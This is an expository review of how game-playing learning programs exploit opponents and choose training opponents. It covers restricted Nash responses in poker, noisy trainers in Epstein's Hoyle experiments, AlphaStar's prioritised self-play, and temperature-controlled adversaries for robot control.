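The restricted response to A60 won six times as much from A60 as the near-optimal policy did, but did about 44 millibets a hand worse against the other seven programs. If opponents are drawn from these eight programs, with the other seven equally likely, the restricted response does better overall than the near-optimal policy once A60 makes up more than about 8% of opponents. The pure best response overtakes the restricted response only when A60's share passes about 23%. These figures assume that no opponent is trying to exploit the learner.

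The restricted responses also worked well when the model of the opponent was slightly wrong. The response built for S1399 won 105 a hand against S1239, a very similar opponent, only 6 less than the response built for S1239 won.

Johanson and colleagues then gave one adaptive player four restricted responses to choose from during a match, and another the four corresponding best responses. Each played matches of 1,000 hands, including some against two competition programs that other developers had written. Against those two programs, the player with restricted responses won more than the near-optimal policy did, while the player with best responses did poorly. Two programs are a small sample, but this is the most realistic test in the paper, since competitors rarely have a model of the exact program they will meet.

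### Errors in the model

The guarantee behind restricted Nash response covers winnings against the model, but the real opponent may play differently. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) shows how much results against the two can differ. The test opponent, modelled on a program called Orange, was a little too aggressive but close to optimal, so there was little to win from it. With a model built from a million games, raising $p$ kept improving results against the model but made results against the real program markedly worse, because the learner was exploiting accidents in the data. With fewer than 100,000 games, raising $p$ made the policy both easier to exploit and less profitable.

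A model built from a million more realistic games, in which the program played itself, was useless for this purpose. The program avoided many situations in self-play, so the model defaulted to calling in them. The learner then exploited a habit of calling that the real program didn't have.

Johanson and Bowling fixed much of this by setting the confidence separately for each situation. In their data biased response, the opponent follows the model in situation $I$ with a probability that depends on the number of observations $n(I)$. One version uses

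$$p(I)=p_{\max}\,\frac{n(I)}{n(I)+1}$$

The training opponent mostly follows the model in situations that appear often in the records, but it can play anything in situations that never appear, so the learner prepares for the worst there. This version did not overfit even with $p_{\max}=1$. A similar rule, in which confidence rises steadily over the first ten observations, gave useful policies from self-play data and did little harm with as few as 100 games. Ignoring the model only in situations with no observations was not enough, because a single observation can also mislead.

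Johanson and Bowling assumed they could see both players' cards after every game. In ordinary poker, a player who folds keeps their cards hidden, so the records omit many of the hands that would explain the opponent's decisions. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) examines how much a player can learn about this hidden behaviour without giving up its guaranteed minimum.

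In large games, a program can only search a few moves ahead and has to estimate what happens after that. Earlier methods assumed perfect play beyond the search limit, so they ignored any mistakes the opponent would make later. Milec and colleagues keep using the opponent model beyond that limit. In their example, a game of Battleships on a two-by-two board, the opponent always fires at the top-left corner last, so hiding the ship there wins every time. The earlier method missed this when it looked only one or two opponent moves ahead and scored 0.25, the value of the game, while the new method scored 1. In Leduc poker, the new method won 4.2 a game against one predictable opponent, compared with 1 for the older method. Against randomly generated opponents, the difference was small, 2.54 to 2.48.

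### Adapting after a few games

A designer may know roughly what kinds of opponent to expect without having millions of recorded hands from any of them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *L2E*, short for Learning to Exploit, trained a policy to be a good starting point for adaptation. Let $\theta$ be the settings of the policy's neural network and $L_i(\theta)$ its average loss against training opponent $i$. After a few games against that opponent, the learner adjusts its settings by a small step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that reduces the loss. Training chooses the starting point that gives the best results after the adjustment:

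$$\min_\theta\sum_i L_i\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)\big)$$

The method also generates its own training opponents. Some learn to limit how much the policy gains by adapting to them. Others get a bonus for behaving differently from the opponents already in the collection.

Wu and colleagues tested L2E in Leduc poker, allowing three adjustments for each new opponent. L2E averaged +1.34 a game against a player that always calls and +0.38 against one that bets according to the strength of its hand. A competing method that built an explicit model of the opponent from the same small amount of play averaged −0.01 and −0.13 against the same two opponents. L2E roughly broke even against a near-optimal opponent, at −0.03. Against an opponent that moved at random, it averaged +0.42, while a standard adaptation method averaged +1.27.

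In rock-paper-scissors, L2E learned a starting policy that was close to uniform play but not exactly uniform. Against an opponent that always plays rock, three adjustments brought it close to always playing paper. Exactly uniform play is the safest policy, but a policy that started there adapted much more slowly. Milec and colleagues note that L2E offers no guarantee on how much it could lose.

In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a transformer network to predict the opponent's actions and adapt its own play during a match. They used 50 opponents, all distorted versions of an optimal Leduc policy. The network learned to imitate a best response against very exploitable opponents and a blend of best response and optimal play against stronger ones. Against 12 new opponents of the same general types, it won an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand more than the optimal policy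 did on the same deals. Most of that gain came from one wildly aggressive opponent, against which it gained 0.821. Without that opponent, the average gain was about 0.04, and against a player that called slightly too often, the network did 0.171 worse than the optimal policy.

Caen and colleagues describe the network as close to optimal in safety because it does 0.05 a hand worse than optimal play against the optimal policy. This is weak evidence, because a match against a strong opponent can leave most of a policy's exploitability undetected, as the earlier Leduc results showed.

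### Exploiting mistakes within a limit

In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) define safe exploitation as profiting from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. They note that existing methods usually start from a known equilibrium, which limits them to small games.

One approach, from Ganzfried and Sandholm, tracks how much it has gained from the opponent's mistakes and risks no more than that. It works only if the opponent makes mistakes that an optimal policy profits from automatically, and the rock-heavy opponent never does.

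In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) get around this by allowing a small fixed loss over the whole match. Their algorithm plays the optimal policy almost all the time and gives a little weight to a second policy that learns from results. Whenever the optimal policy seems to be missing a large profit, the algorithm doubles the weight on the learning policy. In rock-paper-scissors the expected loss is at most 2 points, however long the match, whereas the restricted response that plays rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3 of the time could lose 333 points in 1,000 rounds. Against a fixed opponent with a bias, the algorithm's winnings eventually grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

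The guarantee holds for rock-paper-scissors because the optimal policy gives every move a probability above zero, but the settings in the proof are so cautious that the algorithm can take a long time to move away from uniform play. In a match of 1,000 rounds, the learning policy starts with a weight of about 1/141. The algorithm doubles that weight only after estimating that some other policy would have won about 560 points more than uniform play. Always playing paper against the rock-heavy opponent would win only about 250 points in the whole match, so the algorithm would probably still be playing almost uniformly at the end.

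In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) limit the expected loss per hand instead. Their program records how often the opponent takes each action in groups of similar situations. It treats a difference from optimal play as real only when the statistical evidence is strong, and then assumes the smallest difference consistent with that evidence. From this model it computes restricted responses at several values of $p$. It calculates the exact exploitability of each response before using it, and rejects any whose exploitability is above a set limit. An error in the model can therefore reduce the program's winnings but cannot raise its expected loss above that limit.

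With a budget of 0.15 chips a hand, the program earned 0.209 more than optimal play across 24 flawed Leduc opponents. With perfect knowledge of each opponent, it would have earned 1.169. A player that used the same model but flipped a coin between a best response and optimal play earned slightly more, 0.227, but its exploitability was as high as 2.04. Li and Huang also tested the program against an adversary that computed a new best response each time the program changed its policy. The program's worst expected loss was 0.063 a hand, while the same system without the budget lost 1.79 a hand on average. The check requires calculating exploitability exactly, so it works only in small games.

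An opponent may also change its habits partway through a match. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) gives the learner a budget that limits how far it can depart, in total, from a fixed, near-optimal policy during a session. If the opponent's recent actions look too different from its earlier ones, the learner returns to the fixed policy. It also saves some of its budget if a better opportunity seems likely later. In Leduc, this gained 0.072 on average against weak opponents and lost 0.013 against the worst opponent in the test. Planning ahead let the learner take 78% of the valuable late opportunities, compared with 63% for a version that considered only the current decision.

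A program needs many hands to confirm that an opponent makes small mistakes. Li and Huang estimate that if an opponent takes some action 28% of the time where optimal play would take it 10% of the time, the program needs about 1,000 observations of that kind of situation to confirm the difference. An 800-hand match provides only tens. Among 12 opponents whose errors were spread thinly across the whole game, the program had enough evidence to exploit one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

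## The case for a skilled opponent that makes mistakes

A designer who cannot predict which mistakes an opponent will make can still prepare the learner for mistakes in general by training it against a skilled player that sometimes makes them. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, mentions in passing that a player who wants to teach may do better by playing suboptimal moves.

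### Positions a perfect opponent never allows

The argument for such a trainer concerns coverage, the range of positions in which the learner gets practice. In lose tic-tac-toe, a reversed form of noughts and crosses, whoever completes a line of three loses. Perfect players draw, but X, who moves first, has only one sound opening, the centre. X can then draw by answering each of O's moves with the square directly opposite. X never completes a line through the centre, because O always holds one end of it, and X can't complete a line along one side before O has completed the opposite side and lost.

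A perfect trainer playing X opens in the centre every time, so a learner could play it a thousand times without facing a corner opening. That opening is a mistake that lets O force a win, but the winning play is complicated and the learner has never practised it. The learner's own mistakes do take it to new positions, where the trainer's replies show how to punish those mistakes, but the trainer never makes a mistake for the learner to punish.

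Adding noise fills the gap. Let $\sigma^*(b\mid s)$ be the probability that the perfect trainer plays $b$ in position $s$, and $m(s)$ the number of legal moves. A trainer that picks a random legal move with probability $\varepsilon$ then follows

$$\sigma_\varepsilon(b\mid s)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma^*(b\mid s)+\frac{\varepsilon}{m(s)}$$

Every legal move now has some chance of appearing. With 10% noise, the trainer opens away from the centre in 0.1 × 8/9, or about 9%, of the contests it starts. (The random move is sometimes the right one.)

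If a trainer's mistakes are random, the learner can in principle reach every position, but it will see most of them too rarely to learn much. Suppose a position comes up only after two particular mistakes, one out of seven legal moves and the next out of five. A trainer that moves at random 10% of the time makes both with probability 0.1/7 × 0.1/5, or once in 3,500 games.

The same problem affects programs that train by self-play. *Minibal* (2026), a study of programs that try to give their opponents an even game, notes that positions in self-play differ substantially from those that arise against a much weaker player. The program's estimates of who is winning are less reliable against such a player.

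### Selten's trembling hand

Game theorists had met a similar problem in defining equilibrium. An equilibrium policy only has to be a best response to what the opponent does, so it can include foolish moves in positions the opponent never allows. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, proposed a stricter requirement, now known as trembling-hand perfection. Weibull (2015), in *Lecture 4*, describes the players as having trembling hands and knowing it.

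Suppose an opponent can either end the game immediately in a draw or make a mistake that lets the learner choose the result. The learner's policy affects the result only if the opponent makes the mistake.

| Learner's choice after a slip | Average if the opponent never slips | Average if it slips 10% of the time | Average against the worst opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the win | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |
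| Settle for a draw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Throw the game away | 0 | −0.1 | −1 |

Training against an opponent that never makes mistakes gives the learner no reason to prefer winning, drawing or losing after a mistake, because that situation never arises. The minimax guarantee rules out losing but still allows the learner to settle for a draw. If the opponent has any chance of making the mistake, taking the win is the only best response.

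Formally, a trembling-hand perfect policy $\pi$ must be a best response to every policy in some sequence $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ that approaches the opponent's equilibrium policy $\sigma^*$:

$$\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}v(\pi',\sigma_k)\ \text{ for every } k,\qquad \sigma_k\to\sigma^*,\qquad \sigma_k(b\mid s)>0\ \text{ for every legal } b$$

The opponent's policy must meet the same condition. In games with several moves, each player must also allow for its own later slips.

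Selten lets the error rate shrink towards zero, but a training opponent has to make mistakes often enough for the learner to learn from them. If the opponent in the table slipped only once in 1,000 games, the learner would need thousands of games to learn how to respond.

A high error rate causes a different problem because it rewards unsound play. Suppose the learner can either take a draw or set a trap. The trap wins unless the opponent finds the one correct reply among seven legal moves, in which case the learner loses. A noisy opponent misses the reply with probability $6\varepsilon/7$, so the trap's average score is $12\varepsilon/7-1$. This score is −0.83 at 10% noise and +0.20 at 70%, and the trap becomes better than the draw at about 58%. A learner trained against 70% noise would be right to set the trap in training, but the trap would lose against a good player.

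Training against an opponent that slips uniformly also doesn't teach the learner where a real opponent is weak. Milec and colleagues describe a tic-tac-toe opponent that answers one safe opening correctly but makes a losing reply to a corner opening. A perfect player might choose either opening, so the learner needs to know something about this particular opponent to prefer the corner.

### Epstein's experiments with Hoyle

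In *Toward an Ideal Trainer* (1994), Epstein used a program called Hoyle to test how a trainer's errors affect a learner. Hoyle starts with the rules of a game and some general knowledge about board games. It chooses moves using 23 procedures called Advisors. Seven have priority and handle clear cases, such as an immediate win. If they do not decide the move, the other 16 rate the legal moves from 0 to 10, and Hoyle plays the one with the most support. No Advisor searches more than two moves ahead. Hoyle improves by storing information from play, including openings and their results, positions it has proved won or lost, and moves that successful opponents made.

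The three games were tic-tac-toe, lose tic-tac-toe and achi. In achi, each player places four pieces on a nine-point board, then slides one piece at a time into the empty point to try to get three in a row. All three games end in a draw with perfect play. The trainers were a perfect player, which chose at random between equally good moves, and ten noisy versions of it, which picked a random legal move on 10%, 20%, up to 100% of turns. Epstein also trained Hoyle against itself.

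Training stopped when Hoyle had gone ten contests in a row without losing. Epstein then switched learning off and had Hoyle play 20 contests against each of four challengers: the perfect player, an "expert" with 10% noise, a "novice" with 70%, and a player that always moved at random. She repeated everything five times, so each figure comes from 100 contests.

*Learning in the Right Places* (Epstein, 1993) reports results for lose tic-tac-toe, the hardest of the three games for Hoyle. The table shows Hoyle's reliability, the percentage of contests it did not lose, for selected trainers.

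| Trainer | Perfect challenger | Expert | Novice | Random | Training contests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect player | 100 | 88 | 82 | 81 | 36 |
| 10% noise | 57 | 91 | 84 | 78 | 46 |
| 20% noise | 60 | 96 | 86 | 79 | 69 |
| 40% noise | 58 | 89 | 81 | 86 | 95 |
| 70% noise | 41 | 63 | 83 | 82 | 86 |
| 100% noise | 57 | 66 | 80 | 87 | 58 |
| Hoyle itself | 39 | 54 | 77 | 78 | 71 |

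In the first row, Hoyle had drawn ten straight contests with the perfect trainer before the tests. It never lost to the perfect challenger in the tests, but it lost 12% of its contests to an expert that sometimes erred, 18% to the novice and 19% to a player that moved at random. Weaker opponents beat it more often, as the coverage argument predicts.

Epstein attributes this to what she calls key nodes, a small number of positions from which the learner gets most of what it needs. Hoyle has just one in ordinary tic-tac-toe, apart from its mirror image. X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre, and it is O's turn. O draws by playing on a side and loses by playing in a corner. Hoyle always picks a corner the first time, loses, and plays correctly from then on. X can reach this position without making a mistake, but a perfect trainer that chooses at random between equally good moves may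 never do so. Training against a perfect opponent can therefore leave the learner unprepared even for some positions that perfect players could reach.

### What the noise did

The second player on a nine-square board makes up to four moves, and the chance that a noisy trainer randomises at least one of them is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^4$$

A trainer that makes four moves per game plays at least one of them at random in 34% of games at 10% noise and in 99% at 70% noise. The 10% trainer therefore plays most games perfectly, while the 70% trainer almost never does and picks 2.8 of its four moves at random on average. The effect of a noise setting also depends on the length of the game. Over 40 moves, 10% noise randomises at least one move in nearly 99% of games, and keeping that figure near 34% would take about 1% noise.

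Epstein found that random errors in the trainer were an unreliable way to prepare Hoyle. In lose tic-tac-toe, trainers with 10% and 20% noise raised Hoyle's reliability against the expert from 88% to 91% and 96%, a small gain over 100 contests. Against the perfect challenger, Hoyle's reliability was between 41% and 60% after training with each of the ten noisy trainers.

Noisy trainers taught Hoyle to win more often. After training against 100% noise, it won 41% of its contests against the expert, compared with 27% after perfect training. The perfect player won only 16%, because it chose at random between sound moves and didn't try to set traps. But Hoyle also lost 34% of its contests after training against 100% noise, while the perfect player lost none. This fits the trap calculation, although Hoyle doesn't calculate averages that way.

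Imitation explains part of the damage. One of Hoyle's Advisors recommends moves that a successful opponent has made, so Hoyle can learn errors from a trainer that makes them and still draws or wins. Epstein found that Hoyle could unlearn such moves, but this took time. Random errors also make it harder to tell which moves were responsible for a result. Another Advisor warns against openings that ended in defeat, so if the trainer opens correctly but later slips and loses, that Advisor will warn against the correct opening. This could do serious harm in lose tic-tac-toe, where a player that starts anywhere but the centre always loses to a perfect opponent. Hoyle started half its contests, which may be why its reliability against the perfect challenger was so often near 50%.

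The rule for ending training made things worse. In the tests, the Hoyle trained against pure random play avoided defeat in 87% of contests against a random player. A learner at that level has about a 25% chance of going unbeaten in any given ten contests, so it could finish training with a lot still to learn. A longer streak would be a better test, but Epstein (1993), in *Toward a Theory for Well-Guided Search*, found that after noisy training, requiring 20 contests helped only against more fallible opponents.

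Random errors also differ from the errors of a thinking opponent. A person who misjudges an attack usually follows it up, so the learner gets a connected series of positions in which to find the refutation. A noisy trainer may make a losing move and then play perfectly on the next. Epstein concluded that the useful positions are not scattered at random, so random moves are a poor way to find them.

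### Lessons and practice

Epstein instead alternated two contests against the perfect player, called lessons, with seven in which Hoyle played itself, called practice. The errors in the practice contests come from a player that has reasons for its moves and has recently faced good play. Epstein often saw Hoyle explore positions in practice that were close to those from its lessons. Hoyle also treats its trainer's moves as more reliable than its own, which makes it less likely to learn bad habits from practice.

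She compared the methods under a stricter stopping rule of 20 contests in a row without a loss.

| Training, with the 20-contest rule | Perfect challenger | Expert | Novice | Random | Training contests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect player | 100 | 93 | 80 | 88 | 49 |
| Lessons and practice | 100 | 98 | 97 | 100 | 128 |

Lessons and practice cut losses to the novice from 20% to 3%. They also needed the perfect player for only about 28 of the 128 contests (the lessons), compared with 49 contests under perfect training.

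Lessons and practice probably worked better because of which positions Hoyle practised, rather than because it played more. Epstein also trained Hoyle for longer against the other trainers, by requiring streaks of 50, 75 and 100 contests. In most cases this brought no significant improvement, and the results never came close to those for lessons and practice. This evidence only partly rules out the amount of play as an explanation.

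The size of the effect is less certain. With the ten-contest rule, lessons and practice gave reliability of 95%, 92%, 88% and 90% against the four challengers. That was better than perfect training against the three weaker ones but worse against the perfect player. Moving to the 20-contest rule added only five training contests on average, about one of them a lesson. This seems too little to explain the whole improvement, especially against the random player, where losses fell from 10% to none. Chance may have contributed, and so may the stricter rule, which an unfinished learner is less likely to pass by luck.

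Neither half of the method worked as well alone. Self-training gave the lowest reliability against the perfect player, the expert and the novice, and tied for the lowest against the random player. (Self-play has since worked far better with other learners, including language models.) Epstein points to a similar contrast in backgammon. Tesauro told her that TD-Gammon stopped playing at random much sooner when it trained against Neurogammon, his earlier and weaker program, than when it trained against itself. His report covers only early progress and does not compare the finished players.

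### Larger games and other learners

Epstein's main comparison depends on a perfect trainer, which is available only in games small enough to solve, such as tic-tac-toe, which has 5,478 positions. Hoyle later learned nine men's morris, which has about 7.7 billion positions, against a strong hand-written program that sometimes made mistakes. Hoyle won none of the first 26 contests and nine of the last 24. But Epstein credits two new Advisors for this improvement and did not compare trainers, so the result doesn't show whether the trainer's mistakes helped.

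Hoyle is also an unusual learner. It can change its play after one defeat, while a neural network usually needs many examples, so a network may learn much less from rare mistakes. But the objection about bad examples would be weaker for a network that learns only from its own moves and their results, because it doesn't copy its opponent. There is some evidence that people share Hoyle's difficulties. In *Building a Worthy Opponent*, Epstein describes an experiment in which eight students played the same three games against perfect players. The games' order of difficulty was the same for the students as for Hoyle. The experiment had no noisy trainers, so it doesn't show whether people learn better from an opponent's mistakes.

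The coverage problem does seem to occur with neural networks. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program, which learns from self-play and uses a neural network to guide its search for moves. They tested it on Connect Four, checking every move with an exact solver. The program chose an optimal move 78.5% of the time in its own games but only 58.9% of the time in positions reached by random play. There were just 56 of those positions, and they may have been harder for other reasons. When Kong and colleagues added the solver's advice to the training, the figures rose to 84.9% and 76.8%, narrowing the gap from about 20 percentage points to 8.

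Even a flawed opponent can give narrow practice. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, the fixed opponent was a flawed set of rules that always made the same move in the same situation. A learner trained only against this opponent won 37.8% of four-player games against three copies of it, while a learner trained by self-play won 43.5%. With enough practice and exploration, the first learner should have done at least as well as the second. The suggested explanation is that games against the fixed opponent kept reaching the same few kinds of position. The comparison uses only one training run for each method.

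Designers of self-play programs have long weakened their training games on purpose. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, explains that strong programs playing their best moves produce games with little variety, so AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, sometimes chose other moves during training. If the search has examined move $a$ a total of $N(a)$ times, the program plays it with probability

$$\pi(a)=\frac{N(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

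The setting $\tau$ is called the temperature. If the search examined three moves 60, 30 and 10 times, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, while 0.5 gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. Near zero, the program always plays the move examined most often. Unlike Epstein's noise, this method rarely picks a move that the search rated as terrible, so its errors are closer to those of a thinking player.

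Joshi's own method introduces errors more deliberately. An ordinary search keeps improving the replies it expects from the opponent. Joshi freezes the mix of expected replies after a few looks but keeps searching the player's own moves, so the program steers towards positions that an opponent would misjudge at first sight. In chess, ordinary search produced mostly similar, drawn games. Freezing the replies after about five looks made wins and losses together roughly as common as draws. In settings suitable for training, play was up to 70 rating points stronger than with the usual method, which gives the stronger side an expected score of about 60% against the other. Joshi projects that this would greatly reduce the resources needed for training, but the experiments measured the quality of the games, not what a network would learn from them.

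Stronger evidence that expecting mistakes helps comes from odds chess, in which the stronger side starts without a piece. When the program played without its queen, ordinary search won 35% of games at 800 search steps a move but only 25% at 20,000. Presumably the deeper search found a good answer to every trick and so stopped trying them. When the search kept its predictions of the opponent's replies fixed, the win rate rose from 58% to 82% over the same range. This changed how a trained program searches, so it supports preparing for errors more than it supports any particular way of training.

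The Leela Chess Zero team (Lc0, 2024) fine-tuned a network on games at knight odds against an engine that emulates strong human play, and reported a substantial gain in strength. According to the forum post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, the opponents were Maia networks, which imitate human players. These opponents make human mistakes, which addresses Epstein's complaint about random errors. But the program has had several other improvements, and neither source measures how much of the gain came from the opponents' mistakes.

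Weaker training opponents do not always help. *GIFT* (2026), a study of language models that learn from games, trained a small model on tic-tac-toe against two larger ones. The small model's success rate was 46% with Gemini-2.5-Flash as the opponent and 75% with Qwen3-14B, which the study describes as the stronger opponent. This comparison is less controlled than Epstein's, because the two opponents will differ in the kinds of mistakes they make as well as in how many. Epstein's noisy trainers were all the same perfect player with different error rates.

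## The case for an opponent near the learner's own level

Epstein's noisy trainers made the same share of random moves whether Hoyle had just begun training or nearly finished. A designer can instead tie the opponent's strength to the learner's, so that the learner wins some games and loses others throughout training. The main reason to do this is statistical, since a learner that wins or loses every game cannot use the results to tell its better moves from its worse ones.

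### What a win or a loss can teach

Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, and the learner wins with probability $p$. The variance of the result, meaning its average squared distance from its own average, is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)\,p^2=p(1-p)$$

This is 0 when the learner always loses or always wins, and it peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is one half. (If a loss counts as −1, every figure is four times as large and the peak stays where it is.)

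Variance matters because many learning methods judge a game by comparing it with others. Ananda Kumar (2026), in *ALPHA-KITTEN*, trained agents for the card game Exploding Kittens. One of the methods, GRPO, plays a group of 16 games against the same opponent. If $R_j$ is the result of game $j$, $\mu$ the group's average and $s$ its standard deviation, then every move in game $j$ gets the score

$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\mu}{s}$$

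(In practice, a tiny constant added to $s$ prevents division by zero.) Training makes moves with positive scores more likely and moves with negative scores less likely. If the learner wins one game in 16, each move in that game scores +3.87 and each move in the lost games scores −0.26. If it loses all 16 or wins all 16, every result equals the average, so every score is 0 and the learner learns nothing from the results.

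The chance of losing all 16 is $(1-p)^{16}$.

| Chance of winning a game | Variance of the result | Chance of losing all 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.002% |
| 20% | 0.16 | 3% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.048 | 44% |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 85% |

Larger groups help only partly. Ananda Kumar used groups of 64 games later in training, but a learner with a 1% chance of winning each game would still lose every game in 53% of those groups.

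A similar result holds for methods that don't compare games in groups. Rating systems such as Elo assume that the log odds of winning depend only on the difference between the players' ratings. Under that assumption, a small improvement $\delta$ in the learner's log odds raises its win rate by about $\delta\,p(1-p)$. The random error in a win rate measured over $n$ games is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The improvement divided by the error is therefore

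$$\delta\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$$

and the number of games needed to notice a given improvement is proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$. Compared with an even match, a learner needs about 5 times as many games if it wins 5% of them and about 25 times as many if it wins 1%. The weak point is the assumption that an improvement counts equally against everyone, which fails in games like rock-paper-scissors.

Some methods also train a critic, a second network that estimates the chance of winning from each position. A critic can credit a good move even in a lost game, so these methods learn more from uneven matches. But a critic trained only on defeats will predict defeat from every position, so it can't separate good moves from bad ones either.

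An even match doesn't guarantee that the learner learns anything. Two people tossing a coin are perfectly matched, and neither improves. Let $w(a)$ be the learner's chance of winning after it makes choice $a$. The variance of the result splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p)=\operatorname{Var}\big[w(a)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[w(a)\,(1-w(a))\big]$$

If the learner wins with probability $p$, the variance of the result is $p(1-p)$. Part of this variance comes from the learner's own choices, and the rest comes from everything else, including luck. Suppose the learner picks one of two openings at random and wins 60% of games after one and 40% after the other. It wins half its games overall, so the variance is 0.25, but the choice of opening accounts for only 0.01 of that. So $p(1-p)$ is an upper limit on what the learner can learn from the results, and in a game with a lot of luck it learns far less than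 that.

Exploding Kittens is such a game, since a player who draws one particular card without a defence loses immediately. Lost games often contain good moves. This is probably why one of Ananda Kumar's other methods, which learned from pairs of won and lost games, came to favour the moves from the lost ones.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

To use this argument, a designer needs a supply of opponents and a way to pick the useful ones. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) describes AlphaStar, a program rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. During training, the system regularly saved frozen copies of its agents as future opponents. Ordinary fictitious self-play would pick among these copies at random, but Vinyals and colleagues found that this wasted many games on old copies that the learner beat almost every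 time.

Their alternative, prioritised fictitious self-play, keeps an up-to-date estimate of the learner's win rate $x_B$ against each saved opponent $B$. It then picks $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}$$

where $C$ runs over all the candidates and $f$ is one of two weightings:

$$f_{\text{hard}}(x)=(1-x)^k\qquad\qquad f_{\text{even}}(x)=x(1-x)$$

The first weighting favours opponents that usually beat the learner, and a larger $k$ strengthens this preference. The second is the variance formula again, so it favours even matches. The table shows how often each weighting would pick each of four opponents.

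| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Random choice | Hard, $k=1$ | Hard, $k=2$ | Even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 25% | 3% | 0.2% | 8% |
| 70% | 25% | 17% | 8% | 35% |
| 50% | 25% | 29% | 22% | 42% |
| 10% | 25% | 51% | 70% | 15% |

AlphaStar used the hard weighting by default. Vinyals and colleagues wanted an agent that could beat everyone in the pool, and they warn that an agent trained for a high average win rate may be easy to exploit. They used the even weighting for agents that were losing too much to learn, including struggling main agents and exploiters, which are trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. If an exploiter had less than a 20% chance of beating the current main agents, it spent half its time playing older versions of them, chosen with the even weighting. Even matches were mostly a way to make weak agents good enough to learn from strong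 opponents.

A smaller experiment, on one map and with one pairing of StarCraft's three factions, gives more direct support for near-level opponents. Self-play against the latest version produced a rating of 1,519, compared with 1,273 for prioritised play against past versions and 1,143 for random choice among them. On the usual rating scale, the self-play agent would beat the prioritised-play agent in about four games out of five. But the self-play agent also forgot more. Its win rate against whichever past version was hardest for it averaged 46% over training, compared with about 70% for the other methods. Splitting the games equally between self-play and prioritised play gave the highest rating, 1,540, without the forgetting.

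Weighting the choice of opponents cannot produce even games if none of the available opponents are near the learner's level. Ananda Kumar used the even weighting for the later stage of training, yet in five runs with GRPO the learners were still winning between 66% and 82% of their games at the end. The saved copies were older and weaker than the learner, as were most of the other opponents. These win rates overstate the mismatch, because the learner always moved first in training and the first player wins about 63% of games between these agents. The games in the 66% run were therefore nearly even, and that run produced the winner of the final tournament. This fits the case for evenly matched opponents, but the five runs also differed in their starting policies and opponents, so the evenness of the games may have had little to do with the result.

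### An adversary that starts out random

Worst-case training for robots has a similar problem early on, when an adversary can knock the robot over before it has learned to walk. Reddi and colleagues deal with this by controlling how well the adversary chooses its pushes. Let $q(s,b)$ be the learner's expected future reward if the adversary makes push $b$ in situation $s$. The adversary wants this to be low, so the value of the push to the adversary is $-q(s,b)$. It picks pushes in proportion to the exponential of that value divided by a temperature $\alpha$:

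$$\nu(b\mid s)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-q(s,b)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{b'}\exp\!\big(-q(s,b')/\alpha\big)}$$

(Real pushes vary continuously, so an integral replaces the sum.) Suppose the learner's current policy earns 10 against each of two pushes and 1 against a third.

| Temperature | Chance of the most harmful push | Learner's average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very high | 33% | 7.0 |
| 20 | 44% | 6.0 |
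| 5 | 75% | 3.2 |
| 1 | Nearly 100% | 1.0 |

When the temperature is very high, the adversary pushes at random, so the learner trains for the average case. As the temperature falls towards zero, the adversary chooses the most harmful push more consistently, and the learner's training approaches the worst case. As with AlphaGo Zero's temperature setting, the adversary is more likely to make small mistakes than large ones.

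The learner can follow the same kind of rule with its own temperature, $\beta$. If each side's choices fit the rule given how the other side plays, the pair is a quantal response equilibrium, an idea from McKelvey and Palfrey in 1995. It is a Nash equilibrium for players who make mistakes, and it becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium as both temperatures fall to zero. Reddi and colleagues reach it by adding a bonus for randomness to each side's goal:

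$$\max_\mu\min_\nu\; J(\mu,\nu)+\beta H(\mu)-\alpha H(\nu)$$

Here $J$ is the learner's total reward when it plays $\mu$ and the adversary plays $\nu$. $H$ is entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its choices. A designer can make the adversary more or less competent by changing one number.

The training program lowers the adversary's temperature automatically. It draws temperatures from a probability distribution and shifts that distribution towards zero in small steps, as far as it can while keeping the learner's expected reward above a set minimum. In a hopping task, the temperature fell when the learner was above the minimum and stayed level or rose when it was below. This keeps the adversary about as hostile as the learner can handle at the time.

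Reddi and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated control tasks. They compared each finished policy with one trained without an adversary, first against a new adversary trained to beat it and then under changes to conditions such as mass and friction.

| Training method | Against a new adversary | Under changed conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-strength adversary throughout | −5.7% | +10.1% |
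| Maximum force rises on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Maximum force rises automatically | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Temperature falls automatically | +4.2% | +48.7% |

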